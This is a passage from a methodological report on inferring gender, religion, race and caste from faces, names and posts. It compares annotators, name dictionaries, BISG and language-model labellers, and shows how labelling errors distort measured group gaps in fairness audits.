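Stereotypes are one possible explanation for the low recall. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to use each of 316 physical descriptions for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Participants linked 53% of the descriptions significantly more to one gender than to the others. They linked the fewest descriptions most strongly to non-binary people, and their ratings for that group were the least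 consistent. If few features suggest "non-binary" to most observers, annotators will seldom think of the label when they look at a photo.

The ratings measure what people associate with each gender, so they do not show whether people would judge a real person correctly. The same study asked 16 language models the same questions, and their answers only partly matched the human ratings. The models, especially commercial ones and those trained to follow instructions, declined to answer questions about non-binary people more often than other questions. A researcher who uses a model as an annotator and lets it answer "unclear" should therefore check whether the missing labels are concentrated in one group.

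### Does it matter who the annotator is?

*Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts*, a 2015 paper by Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues, describes an earlier crowdsourcing experiment with a similar design that recorded the workers' own gender and age. Nine workers judged each of 1,000 Twitter users, half of them men and half women. Female workers identified gender correctly about 75.0% of the time and male workers 73.1%. In the paper's table, workers of both sexes recognised about 78% of the women, but female workers recognised 72% of the men and male workers 68%. This suggests that the gap came from judgements of male users, although the paper's conclusion attributes it mainly to women being better at recognising other women.

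A two-point gap is little reason to hire only women. It is small next to the ten points that nine votes added in the later experiment, and with about 9,000 guesses in total it could be partly chance. Practice doesn't seem to matter much either. Among the 1,083 workers in the 2016 experiment, those who judged many users were no more accurate than those who judged few.

The workers' confidence was misleading, so a researcher who kept only the most confident annotators could end up with worse labels. Women were more confident than men even when they were wrong. In a separate task on age, workers aged 18 to 22 and those over 40 were the most confident and the least accurate, while workers in their thirties were the most accurate and the least confident. Workers who were unsure tended to guess an age near their own.

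These comparisons cover only US crowd workers reading English tweets. Knowledge of a community could matter much more when the clues are unfamiliar to outsiders, such as the names, slang or dress of a religious minority. Barnes and colleagues reported the gender and ethnicity of their seven student coders, of whom six were women and one was non-binary, but had too few coders to test whether either characteristic affected the labels.

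### Judging religion

Annotators do much worse at telling a person's religion from a face. *On the Perception of Religious Group Membership from Faces* (Rule, Garrett and Ambady, 2010) used photos of 80 Mormons and 80 members of other religious organisations, all white, from online dating advertisements in which people had stated their religion. The researchers cropped out clothes and jewellery and excluded photos with other details that might give away the answer, such as women with more than one earring in an ear, which the Mormon church discourages. Then 23 non-Mormon students sorted the faces into Mormon and non-Mormon.

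The students labelled 36% of the Mormons as Mormon, but also 30% of the others. Their overall accuracy was about 53%, which is statistically significantly better than chance but no use for labelling individuals. If 2% of a site's users were Mormon, fewer than 3 in 100 of the users such annotators labelled Mormon would be Mormon. The students' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their actual accuracy.

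Real profiles have more clues than these cropped faces, and the annotator's background may help. In earlier research by Rule and colleagues, Mormons were better than non-Mormons at recognising Mormons. But only some believers have the clues that the researchers removed.

Published checks report much higher figures for labels based on written statements. For *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* (2020), Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues wrote a program that searched Reddit for statements such as "I am a Muslim" and labelled the users who made them. To test the program, they had annotators read the matching posts of 100 users and record what they thought each person's attributes were. The annotators' labels matched the program's 94% of the time for gender and 78% for religion.

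The 78% measures how often the program agreed with annotators who read the same posts, not how often it was right, because nobody asked the users what they believed. If someone wrote "I am a Christian" in 2010 and left the church in 2012, both could record "Christian", and this would count as a success. Where they disagreed, the annotators were probably right more often, because a person can recognise jokes and quotations that a search pattern cannot detect. Welch and colleagues note that the true answers cannot be known. The figure is also imprecise. About a third of users in the larger dataset had no religion label, and if the same was true of the 100, the 78% is based on about 66 people and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

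Chen, Weber and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2014), in *U.S. Religious Landscape on Twitter*, did a similar check on about 225,000 American users whose Twitter biographies contained a keyword for one of five religions or for atheism. They read the biographies of 200 users from each group and judged that the label was right for 91% on average. For users labelled Jewish it was only 78%, mostly because of biographies that expressed hostility to Jews, so a study of posts by users labelled Jewish would include posts by antisemites. Other false matches included a journalist who had worked for the newspaper *The Hindu Business Line*.

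Human readers are good at catching such mistakes, so this check is worth doing, but it can estimate only precision, not recall. People who never mention religion in their biographies never enter the dataset, and Chen and colleagues expected this to be true of the vast majority of believers. The check therefore also cannot show whether people who announce their religion resemble those who do not.

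Annotators can disagree even when people have described their religion in their own words. Participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a project that collected people's feedback on language models, gave 137 different descriptions of their religion. Annotators who sorted these into categories agreed on 96% and had to discuss the other five descriptions. One difficulty was how to classify people who feel culturally attached to a religion but call themselves atheists. The researcher has to decide whether the category means cultural attachment or belief, and tell the annotators before they start, because adding more annotators would not settle the question.

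Annotators agree most when they work from names. For *It's All in the Name* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2020), the two researchers each labelled 20,000 heads of household in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, as Muslim or non-Muslim, using the person's name and that of a parent or spouse. They agreed on all but about 18 (99.91%, with a kappa of 0.996). They created this dataset partly because they worried that some people in their other source, a household survey, might have hidden their religion for fear of persecution. If so, an annotator's label could sometimes be more accurate than a self-report.

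However, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi had no self-reports for the 20,000 households, so they could measure only agreement between annotators. They labelled 13.3% of the households as Muslim, while the only outside figure they give is that Muslims make up 15.6% of the state's rural population. In a random sample of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than half a point. The gap could exist even if the labels were right. The population figure counts people rather than households, so the two figures would differ if Muslim families were larger. The names also came from the website of a government sanitation programme, which may not list every community equally well. But both researchers may instead have mistaken some of the same Muslim names for Hindu ones, which would not have lowered their agreement.

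## How much do names reveal about gender and religion?

The two researchers who labelled household heads in Uttar Pradesh from their names agreed almost every time, but that did not show that their labels were correct. In the 2023 version of their study, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi classified another 1,000 names from a national survey that had asked about religion, and 99.2% of their labels matched people's own answers. Fewer than one in ten people in the survey were Muslim, so labelling everybody non-Muslim would have been about 91% accurate. But even if all eight errors were Muslims labelled as non-Muslim, the annotators would still have recognised about nine in ten Muslims.

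Few naming traditions are this informative. How much a researcher can learn from a list of names depends on the country, how much of each name the list includes, and the method used to turn names into labels.

### Four ways to label a name

The simplest method is to look the name up in a name dictionary, which lists names with the group, or mix of groups, that their bearers belong to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, used two such lists to look for discrimination by car lenders and others who generally could not ask borrowers for their race. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the CFPB estimated sex from Social Security records of first names, and race from a Census Bureau list of 151,671 surnames. The surname list covers about 90% of Americans and omits surnames with fewer than 100 bearers.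 The CFPB dropped borrowers whose names it could not match.

Anyone using a name dictionary has to decide how to label ambiguous names. If 800 of the 1,000 people who share a first name are women, labelling all of them as women produces 200 errors. Requiring a name to be at least 95% female avoids those errors, but leaves all 1,000 people without a label.

A character-based classifier learns from the letters in names, so it can label names that are not on any list. The researcher collects names with known labels, and a program cuts each one into short overlapping runs of letters, such as "vas", "sud" and "dev" in "Vasudev". In training, the program gives each run a weight for or against each group. It then labels a new name by adding up the weights of its runs. In Indian data, "dev", from the Sanskrit word for god, counts against the label "Muslim", while "uddin", an Arabic ending meaning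 "of the faith", counts towards it. A dictionary that contains only "Salahuddin" cannot label "Salahudin", but a classifier will usually give both spellings the same label because they share most of their runs.

BISG, which LinkedIn uses and Airbnb rejected, starts with the racial mix of people who have the surname. It then takes account of the person's address with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

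P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ T

P(race | surname) is the share of people with the surname who are of a given race. P(place | race) is the share of all US adults of that race who live in the neighbourhood. T is the sum of their product over all races, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

In the list that the CFPB used, 73% of people called Smith had described themselves as non-Hispanic white. Suppose 22% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Suppose also that the country has 150 million white adults, 30 million Black adults and 50 million others, and that a borrower called Smith lives in a neighbourhood of 800 adults.

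| Step | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Smiths | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Adults in the neighbourhood | 150 | 600 | 50 |
| The same, per million US adults of that group | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Share of Smiths × the row above | 0.73 | 4.40 | 0.05 |
| BISG probability | 14% | 85% | 1% |

The neighbourhood is 75% Black, but the borrower's probability of being Black is 85%, because Black people make up a larger share of Smiths than of all US adults. In a neighbourhood with 750 white adults, 30 Black adults and 20 others, the same calculation gives a borrower called Smith a 94% probability of being white. A researcher who assigns everyone to their most likely group would label every Smith there as white, including those who are Black. Such errors distort measured gaps between groups.

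BISG assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue. For example, an Asian American called Nguyen is more likely than one called Patel to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes work by Greengard and Gelman, who analysed the resulting bias and proposed using state voter files to reduce it. These files show how often each surname occurs in each place.

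The method could work for religion too, but it would need one table of surnames by religion and another of religions by place. The US census does not collect data on religion, so it can't supply either table. For gender, an address would add almost nothing, because most neighbourhoods have about as many women as men.

A language model needs no tables or labelled examples. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) gave models a person's full name and county or region. The prompt told them they were experts in that country's names, listed the permitted answers and asked for one. The study tested this on 10,000 registered voters from each of Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. Each sample had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters.

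| Method, Florida sample | All voters correct | Black voters correct |
|---|---|---|
| BISG | 68.2% | 48.8% |
| BISG with first and middle names added | 78.0% | 67.0% |
| Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash | 83.8% | 81.7% |

BISG would do better on a random sample of voters, because about 60% of voters in the two states are white and it labels white voters more accurately than most others. Gemini was almost as accurate without the address. Its accuracy was 82.8% with the full name alone but only 69.7% with the surname alone, so first and middle names carry much of the information. Dasanaike also checked whether the model had memorised published voter files. The model still outperformed BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files are never posted publicly.

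The choice of model and prompt can matter more than the choice between a model and BISG. When Dasanaike shortened the prompt to little more than the name and place, GPT-4o gave answers outside the permitted categories for 1,842 of 2,000 voters. GPT-5.4 mini was right about 73% of the time with its reasoning mode off, but with reasoning set to high it labelled 91% of voters white and was right 33% of the time. Newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in all four states. A researcher therefore cannot assume one model's published accuracy will hold for another model, or even for the same model with different settings.

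### The gender of ChatGPT's users

The best-known recent statistics based on first names are about ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users with classifiable names, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. The company presented this as evidence that an early gender gap had closed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* says only that the share was "over half" in the first quarter of 2026 and still growing.

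OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) states that the company does not collect users' gender, so it has to use names. Its program matches first names against outside lists, accepts a name only if more than 95% of its bearers have the same gender, and leaves out users with other names. The notes that accompany the data describe the result as a "name-associated category" and warn that it is "not self-identified gender".

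Excluding users whose names cannot be classified can leave the share of women very uncertain, even if every label is correct. Suppose 1,000 people use a service and 700 have classifiable names, of which 52%, or 364, are feminine. If none of the other 300 users are women, the true share of women is 36.4%. If all 300 are women, it is 66.4%. The gap between these limits always equals the share of users left out, here 30 percentage points, and collecting more users does not reduce it.

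The extremes are unlikely. If between 40% and 60% of the unlabelled users are women, the true share is between 48.4% and 54.4%. Even this narrower range includes a small majority of men, so the 52% figure cannot show that women have overtaken men among ChatGPT's users. Calculating the limits for ChatGPT itself would require the share of users with classifiable names, which neither of OpenAI's two announcements gives.

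The rise since 2024 is more convincing. In the invented case, a feminine share of 37% would mean that the true share of women was between 25.9% and 55.9%. This range overlaps with the one for 52%, so the share of women among all users could have stayed the same. But if it had stayed at 46%, for example, women would have had to make up two-thirds of the unlabelled users in January 2024 and only one-third 18 months later. It is hard to think of a reason for such a reversal. The gap very probably narrowed, though perhaps not by exactly 15 points.

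The unit also changes between OpenAI's publications. The 37% and 52% figures are shares of users, while the monthly data files contain shares of messages. In the message data, a person who sends 50 messages a month counts 50 times as much as someone who sends one. If women made up 52% of users but sent 10% fewer messages each than men, they would send only 49% of the messages. Anyone who joins the two series could mistake this difference in units for a change over time.

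### Why first names work better in some countries

A 95% threshold limits errors only if the name list matches the people being labelled. "Andrea" passes as female in a US list, so that list would mislabel nearly all Italian Andreas as women. Separate lists for each country can avoid this, but a user's current location does not always show which list is right.

In some traditions, first names reveal little about gender. Sikh parents give names such as Gurpreet and Harpreet to both girls and boys. The second name, Kaur for women or Singh for men, often distinguishes them, but a program that reads only first names misses it. Chinese names lose information about gender when people write them in the Latin alphabet. "Wei" can stand for some characters that parents choose mostly for sons and others that they choose mostly for daughters.

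A strict threshold for classifying names by gender excludes users of some nationalities far more often than others. A service could gain millions of users in China or Punjab without much effect on its published gender share, because few of them would have classifiable names. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, so the mix of naming traditions among its users was changing while it measured the gender gap. The classifiable share by country would show how much this affects the measured gap.

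### Religion in South Asian names

South Asian names are unusually informative about religion because the main religious communities draw on different languages. Muslim names come mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, while Hindu names have roots in Sanskrit or the Dravidian languages of southern India. As a result, some sounds occur mainly in one community's names. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi traced one model's decisions to individual letters and found that F, Q and Z counted most towards "Muslim", and X, V and P most towards "non-Muslim". Sanskrit lacks the sounds that F, Q and Z represent, and Classical Arabic has no P or V.

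Custom reinforces the difference, as Islamic naming guides in South Asia recommend Arabic names from the Quran and advise against names that resemble Hindu ones. In a Pew Research Center survey from 2019–2020, less than 1% of marriages were between people of different religions, and 98% of respondents still followed the religion they had grown up in. The name that parents chose decades ago is therefore usually a good sign of the adult's religious community.

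Names are much less useful for separating the other religions. Hindu, Sikh, Jain and Buddhist names share Indic roots, and in one large reference list 52% of Jain names and 26% of Sikh names also appear as Hindu names. Christian names are less distinctive than they look, because some Hindu families choose them to sound modern and many converts to Christianity keep their original names. In southern India, people often use initials and the name of a village, which gives a program less information to use.

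Name2community, which Susewind published in 2015, is the standard dictionary for inferring religion from names. Its reference list came from a website of children's names and a matrimonial site. The program looks up each part of a name by spelling and again by pronunciation, so that Chowdhury and Chaudry count as the same name. It then combines the matches into a certainty index between 0 and 1 for each religion and chooses the highest. For the invented name Mohammad Ram Lal Yadav, it chooses Hindu, with an index of only 0.33. The index is not a probability, because the list records whether a name occurs in a community but not how often.

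To test Name2community, Susewind needed people whose religion he could determine without asking them, and two legal rules identified many of them. Only Muslims may go on the Hajj, and Muslims cannot claim the university places that India reserves for Scheduled Castes, groups that Hindu society historically treated as untouchable. He combined 10,249 pilgrims and 2,305 students from Uttar Pradesh with 6,752 election candidates whom another researcher had labelled by hand. Name2community recognised 96% of the Muslims, and 95% of the people it labelled Muslim were Muslim. It could not classify 5% of the names.

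The program did worse on ordinary villagers. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi trained character-based classifiers on a survey of about 115,000 rural households in 17 Indian states, keeping back about 11,500 of them for testing. They also tested on the 20,000 household heads from Uttar Pradesh. The table gives the percentages from their article for Name2community and for a support vector machine, the type of classifier they preferred.

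| Test data and names used | Method | Names classified | Precision, Muslims | Recall, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National survey, own name | Name2community | 65% | 90% | 86% |
| | Support vector machine | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| National survey, with relative's name | Name2community | 73% | 92% | 87% |
| | Support vector machine | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Uttar Pradesh, own name | Name2community | 57% | 93% | 83% |
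| | Support vector machine | 100% | 83% | 88% |
| Uttar Pradesh, with relative's name | Name2community | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| | Support vector machine | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Name2community's precision and recall look respectable only because they exclude the names it could not classify. In the first row, it recognised 86% of the Muslims among the 65% of people it could label. If Muslims were equally common among the people it could not label, it found only about 56% of all the Muslims in the test. It processed 0.4 names a second and took more than eight hours on the national test set, compared with less than a second for the classifier.

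Differences between the people tested probably explain part of the gap between the two tests of Name2community. Pilgrims may come from more devout families, which tend to give their children more distinctive names, and the lists of pilgrims and students included the name of a father or another male relative. In the Uttar Pradesh data, about 60% of household heads had only a first name on record. For people with only a first name, the character-based classifiers reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 85%, compared with about 96% for people with a first and last name. Adding a parent's or spouse's name made up most of the difference. Researchers should therefore check whether the names in a test were as complete as the names they want to label before relying on its published accuracy.

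In the national survey, people stated their own religion, but in Uttar Pradesh the labels came only from the two annotators, who read the same names as the classifier. Any mistake they share with the classifier is therefore counted as correct.

The classifier was less accurate for women when it was given only their own names. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi attribute this to the training data, in which only about 10% of the people were women. Adding the name of a parent or spouse brought the results for women up to the overall level. This works in India because families nearly always share a religion, but it would introduce errors in countries where interfaith marriages are common.

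### Lebanese sects and Indian castes

Lebanon is a harder test because it has many religious communities, and most of them speak Arabic. Its electoral register records each voter's sect, so Dasanaike could check individual labels. He drew 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects and gave the models each voter's name and region. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, with 66.5% correct, and GPT-4o came second.

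| Sect | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Shia | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Sunni | 77.4% | 51.4% |
| Maronite | 72.6% | 63.6% |
| Druze | 55.4% | 49.6% |
| Greek Orthodox | 43.2% | 31.4% |
| Greek Catholic | 34.2% | 6.0% |
| All seven | 66.5% | 55.5% |

Armenians are easy to recognise because most of their surnames end in "-ian", but Greek Orthodox and Greek Catholic families have come to use similar names. No method can tell apart two people with the same name from the same region, so a better model could improve these figures only up to a point. Random guessing among the seven sects would be right 14% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than that on Greek Catholics, so it must have placed nearly all of them in other sects.

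Gemini's accuracy would probably be higher than 66.5% on a random sample of Lebanese voters. This sample gives every sect the same weight, but Sunni and Shia voters are the two largest groups in the country, and Gemini labelled both fairly well. For a study of Greek Catholics, the only relevant figure is the one in the Greek Catholic row.

Dasanaike also built a version of BISG for Lebanon, taking the frequency of each name in each sect from the register itself. With the same regions, it reached about 63%, close to Gemini and better than the other models. It improved further with smaller districts, since Druze and Greek Catholics in particular are concentrated in certain places. BISG would normally lack the advantage of these name frequencies, because a researcher who has a register of names and sects doesn't need to guess anyone's sect. Still, the result suggests that knowing an address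 can help as much as using a better model when communities live apart and have similar names.

Accuracy can vary just as widely within one country. Dasanaike asked models to sort Indians into four official caste categories. Gemini was right for 75.3% of people in land records from Bihar, where many surnames indicate caste, but for only 57.7% of elected village heads in Rajasthan, where fewer do. It also distinguished Scheduled Caste from Scheduled Tribe members of parliament with 99.2% accuracy, but there were only 131 of them and, as they are public figures, the model may have recalled who some of them were. Dasanaike raises the same risk for a similar test on US officials.

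### When a group's share is right but the labels are wrong

Dasanaike had no individual answers on religion for India as a whole, so he had models label people on the electoral rolls and compared the resulting shares with the census.

| Religion | Census | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 79.8% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Muslim | 14.2% | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Christian | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
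| Sikh | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Buddhist | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Jain | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Other | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Average error, in points | n/a | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A group's estimated share is correct whenever the number of members a model misses equals the number of outsiders it wrongly includes, so an average error of 0.3 percentage points does not mean that 99.7% of the labels were right. If a model labels 1,000 Christians as Hindu and 1,000 Hindus as Christian, both groups' shares are still correct even though 2,000 people have the wrong label.

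Precision and recall determine how well the errors balance. The number of correct labels equals recall multiplied by the true size of the group, and it also equals precision multiplied by the number of people given the label. Setting these equal gives:

estimated share ÷ true share = recall ÷ precision

The estimated share is therefore right when precision and recall are equal, even if both are low. A labeller with 60% precision and 60% recall gets the share exactly right, although four in ten of the people it labels as members are not members.

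Two of the classifiers tested in Uttar Pradesh show the same effect with real data. The annotators had labelled 2,663 of the 20,000 household heads, or 13.3%, as Muslim. When it also used relatives' names, the support vector machine missed 168 of them and wrongly labelled 149 others as Muslim, which gave a share of 13.2%. A neural network had higher precision, at 98% compared with 94%, but its recall was only 82.5%. It missed 466 Muslims and wrongly labelled just 36 others, which gave a share of 11.2%. The neural network is therefore better for finding people who are very likely to be Muslim, but the support vector machine gives a more accurate estimate of how many Muslims there are.

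If a program misses more Muslims than it wrongly adds, its estimate of the Muslim share will be too low however many voters it covers. *What's in a name?*, a poster on Susewind's method, describes estimates of the share of voters with Muslim names at 893,359 Indian polling booths, where official statistics covered only 676 districts. It says that "across millions of voters, errors cancel each other out", but this applies only to chance variation, which shrinks as the number of voters grows.

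The balance also changes from place to place. The support vector machine missed about 6.3% of Muslims and mislabelled about 0.9% of everyone else. If these rates were the same everywhere, the estimate for a polling booth where 2% of voters are Muslim would be 2.7%, more than a third too high. The estimate would be 47% where half of voters are Muslim, and 84% where 90% are. A map of these estimates would make Hindus and Muslims look less segregated than they are, even if the state total was almost perfect.

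A low average error can also hide large mistakes about small groups. Gemini found fewer than a third of the expected number of Buddhists, but this added only half a percentage point to the error for one of the seven categories in the average. Much of the shortfall is probably due to surnames that Buddhists and Hindus share. Many Indian Buddhists come from families that left Hinduism in the movement that B. R. Ambedkar, a leader of India's Scheduled Castes, started in 1956, and they often kept their surnames. Labelling every Indian as Hindu would give an average error of 5.8 points, only slightly worse than the 5.1 points of Qwen3.5-Plus, the weakest model in the comparison.

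The census is also an imperfect standard, because it counts everyone, while the electoral rolls list only registered adults. Muslims in India are younger on average than Hindus, so they should make up a slightly smaller share of adults than of the whole population. A model that labelled every voter correctly would therefore not reproduce the census exactly, and some of Gemini's close match could be luck.

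Estimates for other countries follow the same pattern as the individual labels, with larger errors where groups share names.

| Country and group | Official share | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia, Yezidis | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Nepal, Chhetri | 16.6% | 20.8% |
| Uganda, Baganda | 16.5% | 24.7% |
| Chile, Mapuche | 9.9% | 4.0% |
| Costa Rica, Indigenous people | 2.4% | 0.2% |

Models tended to assign ambiguous names to the largest group. This is a sensible guess for any one person, but across a whole country it overstates the size of the majority and can leave a minority almost entirely missing from the results. Gemini, for example, labelled almost no Indigenous Costa Ricans as Indigenous, because most of them have Spanish names.

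### What a name cannot show

A name is mainly evidence of what parents chose, often decades ago, not of belief or practice. A perfect classifier of names would label a man from a Muslim family as Muslim even if he had stopped believing at twenty. Similarly, the Lebanese register records the sect in which the state has registered a voter, so a model that matched every entry could still be wrong about people's faith.

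A name usually doesn't show that someone has converted. Only 0.4% of respondents in the Pew survey of India said they had converted to Christianity, so missing them hardly affects national shares. But a study of Indian Christians could miss many of its most interesting cases, because a program will classify converts as Hindu if they kept their names.

Some people choose names that are hard to classify. *Secularism's Names*, an essay about rationalist, humanist and atheist activists in India, describes how some activists remove religious and caste connotations from their names, while others combine connotations from several communities. A real Mohammad Ram Lal Yadav might have combined names for this reason, and "Hindu" would be the wrong label for someone who wanted to belong to no religion. Members of minorities may also change their names to avoid discrimination, and name-based labels will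 then fail to identify them as members of those minorities.

Names are similarly limited as evidence of gender, because parents usually choose a girl's or a boy's name according to the sex recorded at birth, which doesn't reflect how the child will later identify. A trans woman who still uses her old first name on her account will get the wrong label, though the label will probably be right if she has changed it.

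A program with only two gender labels mislabels or drops non-binary people, even if it has a threshold for ambiguous names. It counts a non-binary person called Elizabeth as a woman because the name passes the threshold. If the same person changes their name to Robin, which both women and men use, the program drops them from the data. Non-binary people who choose neutral names will therefore be missing from the statistics more often than other users, and they would be among the people OpenAI's published percentages leave out.

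## What do wrong labels do to a measured gap between groups?

Wrong labels usually shrink the measured gap between two groups, because each labelled group includes people who belong to the other. Errors in both directions add to this effect, although they can cancel out in an estimate of a group's share.

The effect of wrong labels on a measured gap depends on who is mislabelled. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, a short formula gives the amount by which the gap shrinks. If they are related to the outcome, the measured gap can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction, and you can't tell which from the labelled data alone.

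### How random mistakes shrink a gap

Suppose a network shows men's posts to M people on average and women's posts to W people. Among users labelled as men, a share p really are men, so p is the precision of the label "man", and the other 1 − p are women. If those women are typical of all women and those men are typical of all men, the average for users labelled as men is

pM + (1 − p)W

With q as the precision of the label "woman", the average for users labelled as women is

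qW + (1 − q)M

The difference between the two averages is

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (M − W)

The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one less than the sum of the two labels' precisions. Perfect labels give a multiplier of 1. If annotators guess at random, each label's precision equals its group's base rate, so the precisions add up to 1 and the measured gap is zero. The formula assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their true group, meaning that among people in the same true group, outcomes are unrelated to whether the annotators labelled them correctly.

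In the experiment in which crowd workers guessed gender from tweets, the majority vote was correct for about 87% of the users it labelled as men and 85% of those it labelled as women. These error rates multiply a measured gap by 0.72, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.2. Collecting more users would not correct this, because the estimate would converge on 7.2. The number of users needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher with these labels would need nearly twice as many users as one who knew everybody's gender.

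Wrong labels shrink the measured gap much more when one group is small. Suppose 500 of 10,000 users belong to a religious minority. Annotators correctly label 90% of them but wrongly give the same label to 5% of everyone else.

| Label | Members | Others | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 450 | 475 | 925 | 48.6% |
| Not a member | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 | 99.4% |

Fewer than half of the people labelled as members belong to the minority, and the labels make the minority look almost twice its real size. The measured gap is 0.48 times the true gap, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 4.8 points. If the two groups had been equally large, the same annotators' labels would have shown a gap of 8.5 points. Testing labels on equal numbers of members and outsiders can therefore make them look far more suitable for measuring gaps than they will be in practice.

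Better probabilities do not prevent this if the researcher keeps only the most likely label for each person. *ℓBISG* (2026), by Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, considers an ideal program that gives the exact probability of each race for every combination of name and place. If a researcher uses it to assign everyone to their most likely race, gaps still shrink towards zero, provided the outcome is unrelated to a person's name once race and place are known.

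### What an advertising audit would miss

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) works out how this shrinkage affects audits of online advertising. The auditor buys two advertisements for the same audience at the same time, perhaps one for hip-hop and one for music in general, and compares the racial mix of the people who see each. The audit uses two because one group may be online less or cost more to reach, which would skew the results for a single advertisement. Those factors affect both advertisements equally, so a difference between the two points to the platform's delivery algorithm.

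Auditors have usually built their audiences from voter files that record race, but only a few US states publish such files. Imana and colleagues tested BISG, the method based on surname and address, as an alternative. They applied it to 100,000 voters in North Carolina and assigned a race whenever its probability exceeded 50%. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

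Suppose the algorithm steers a job advertisement away from Black users. The audience has equal numbers of Black and white people, but only 40% of those who see the advertisement are Black. For a neutral advertisement, that share is 50%, so the true gap is 10 points. Under the paper's equations and error rates, an auditor who used BISG would label 46.7% of the people who saw the job advertisement as Black and measure a gap of only 3.3 points.

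When wrong labels shrink a measured gap, an auditor can mistake it for chance. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, each advertisement reached about 650 people. An auditor who knew everyone's race would have detected the bias, but one using BISG to infer race would have missed it when white users were roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as likely as Black users to see the advertisement. Audiences of 30,000 and 60,000 narrowed this range, as did a stricter threshold for assigning a race. At a threshold of 70%, the share of white people among those labelled Black fell from 47% to 38%. But a stricter threshold leaves the auditor with fewer people to target.

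Imana and colleagues also prove that if the algorithm treats both groups equally, the auditor will measure no gap on average, however bad the labels are. Wrong labels could then hide a platform's bias, but they could not make a fair platform look biased more often than chance would. This result depends on the assumption that the algorithm responds to people's actual race and that labelling errors are unrelated to how it treats them. In support of this assumption, they point out that Meta's delivery decisions use detailed behavioural data instead of BISG.

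That support is only partial, because behaviour also varies with where people live. BISG might label a Black user in a mostly white suburb "white", and the algorithm might also show her the same advertisements as her white neighbours. If this were common, the measured gap could exceed the true one. The simulations cannot settle this, because they use invented advertisements and build in the assumption.

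### When the mistakes depend on the outcome

Annotators often rely on cues that are related to what the researcher wants to measure. Readers tend to mistake women who tweet mainly about football for men, and football posts may attract more readers. In the invented example below, annotators label 1,000 women and 1,000 men. They mislabel all 200 women who post about football as men, and 200 of the men who post about other things as women. Network A shows each football post to 150 people and every other post to 100, whoever wrote it. Network B does the same but shows every woman's post to 20 more people.

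| Users | Topic | Label | Readers per post, network A | Readers per post, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 women | Other | Woman | 100 | 120 |
| 200 women | Football | Man | 150 | 170 |
| 400 men | Football | Man | 150 | 150 |
| 400 men | Other | Man | 100 | 100 |
| 200 men | Other | Woman | 100 | 100 |

On network A, men average 120 readers and women 110, a true gap of 10. But users labelled as men average 130 and those labelled as women 100, so the measured gap is 30. Both labels have a precision of 80%, for which the formula would have predicted a gap of 6. On network B, women average 130 readers and men 120, but users labelled as men average 18 more than those labelled as women, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network discriminates against women when it favours them.

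The annotators' accuracy and every label are the same in both cases. The result changes because the women they mislabel have more readers than other women. Measuring only precision and recall on a validation sample would not reveal the problem.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, separated the two effects using real people and prices. They took about 1.85 million voters from 100 ZIP codes (postal areas) who had stated their race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same gender and age group in that ZIP code, so neighbours of the same gender and age group had the same premium, whatever their race. They then used a version of BISG that also uses first names to label each voter with their most likely race.

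The table shows how many dollars each group's average monthly premium is above that of white voters. For the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their stated race, which makes the labelling errors unrelated to the outcome.

| Group | Stated race | Labels, errors unrelated to premiums | Labels, actual premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
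| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

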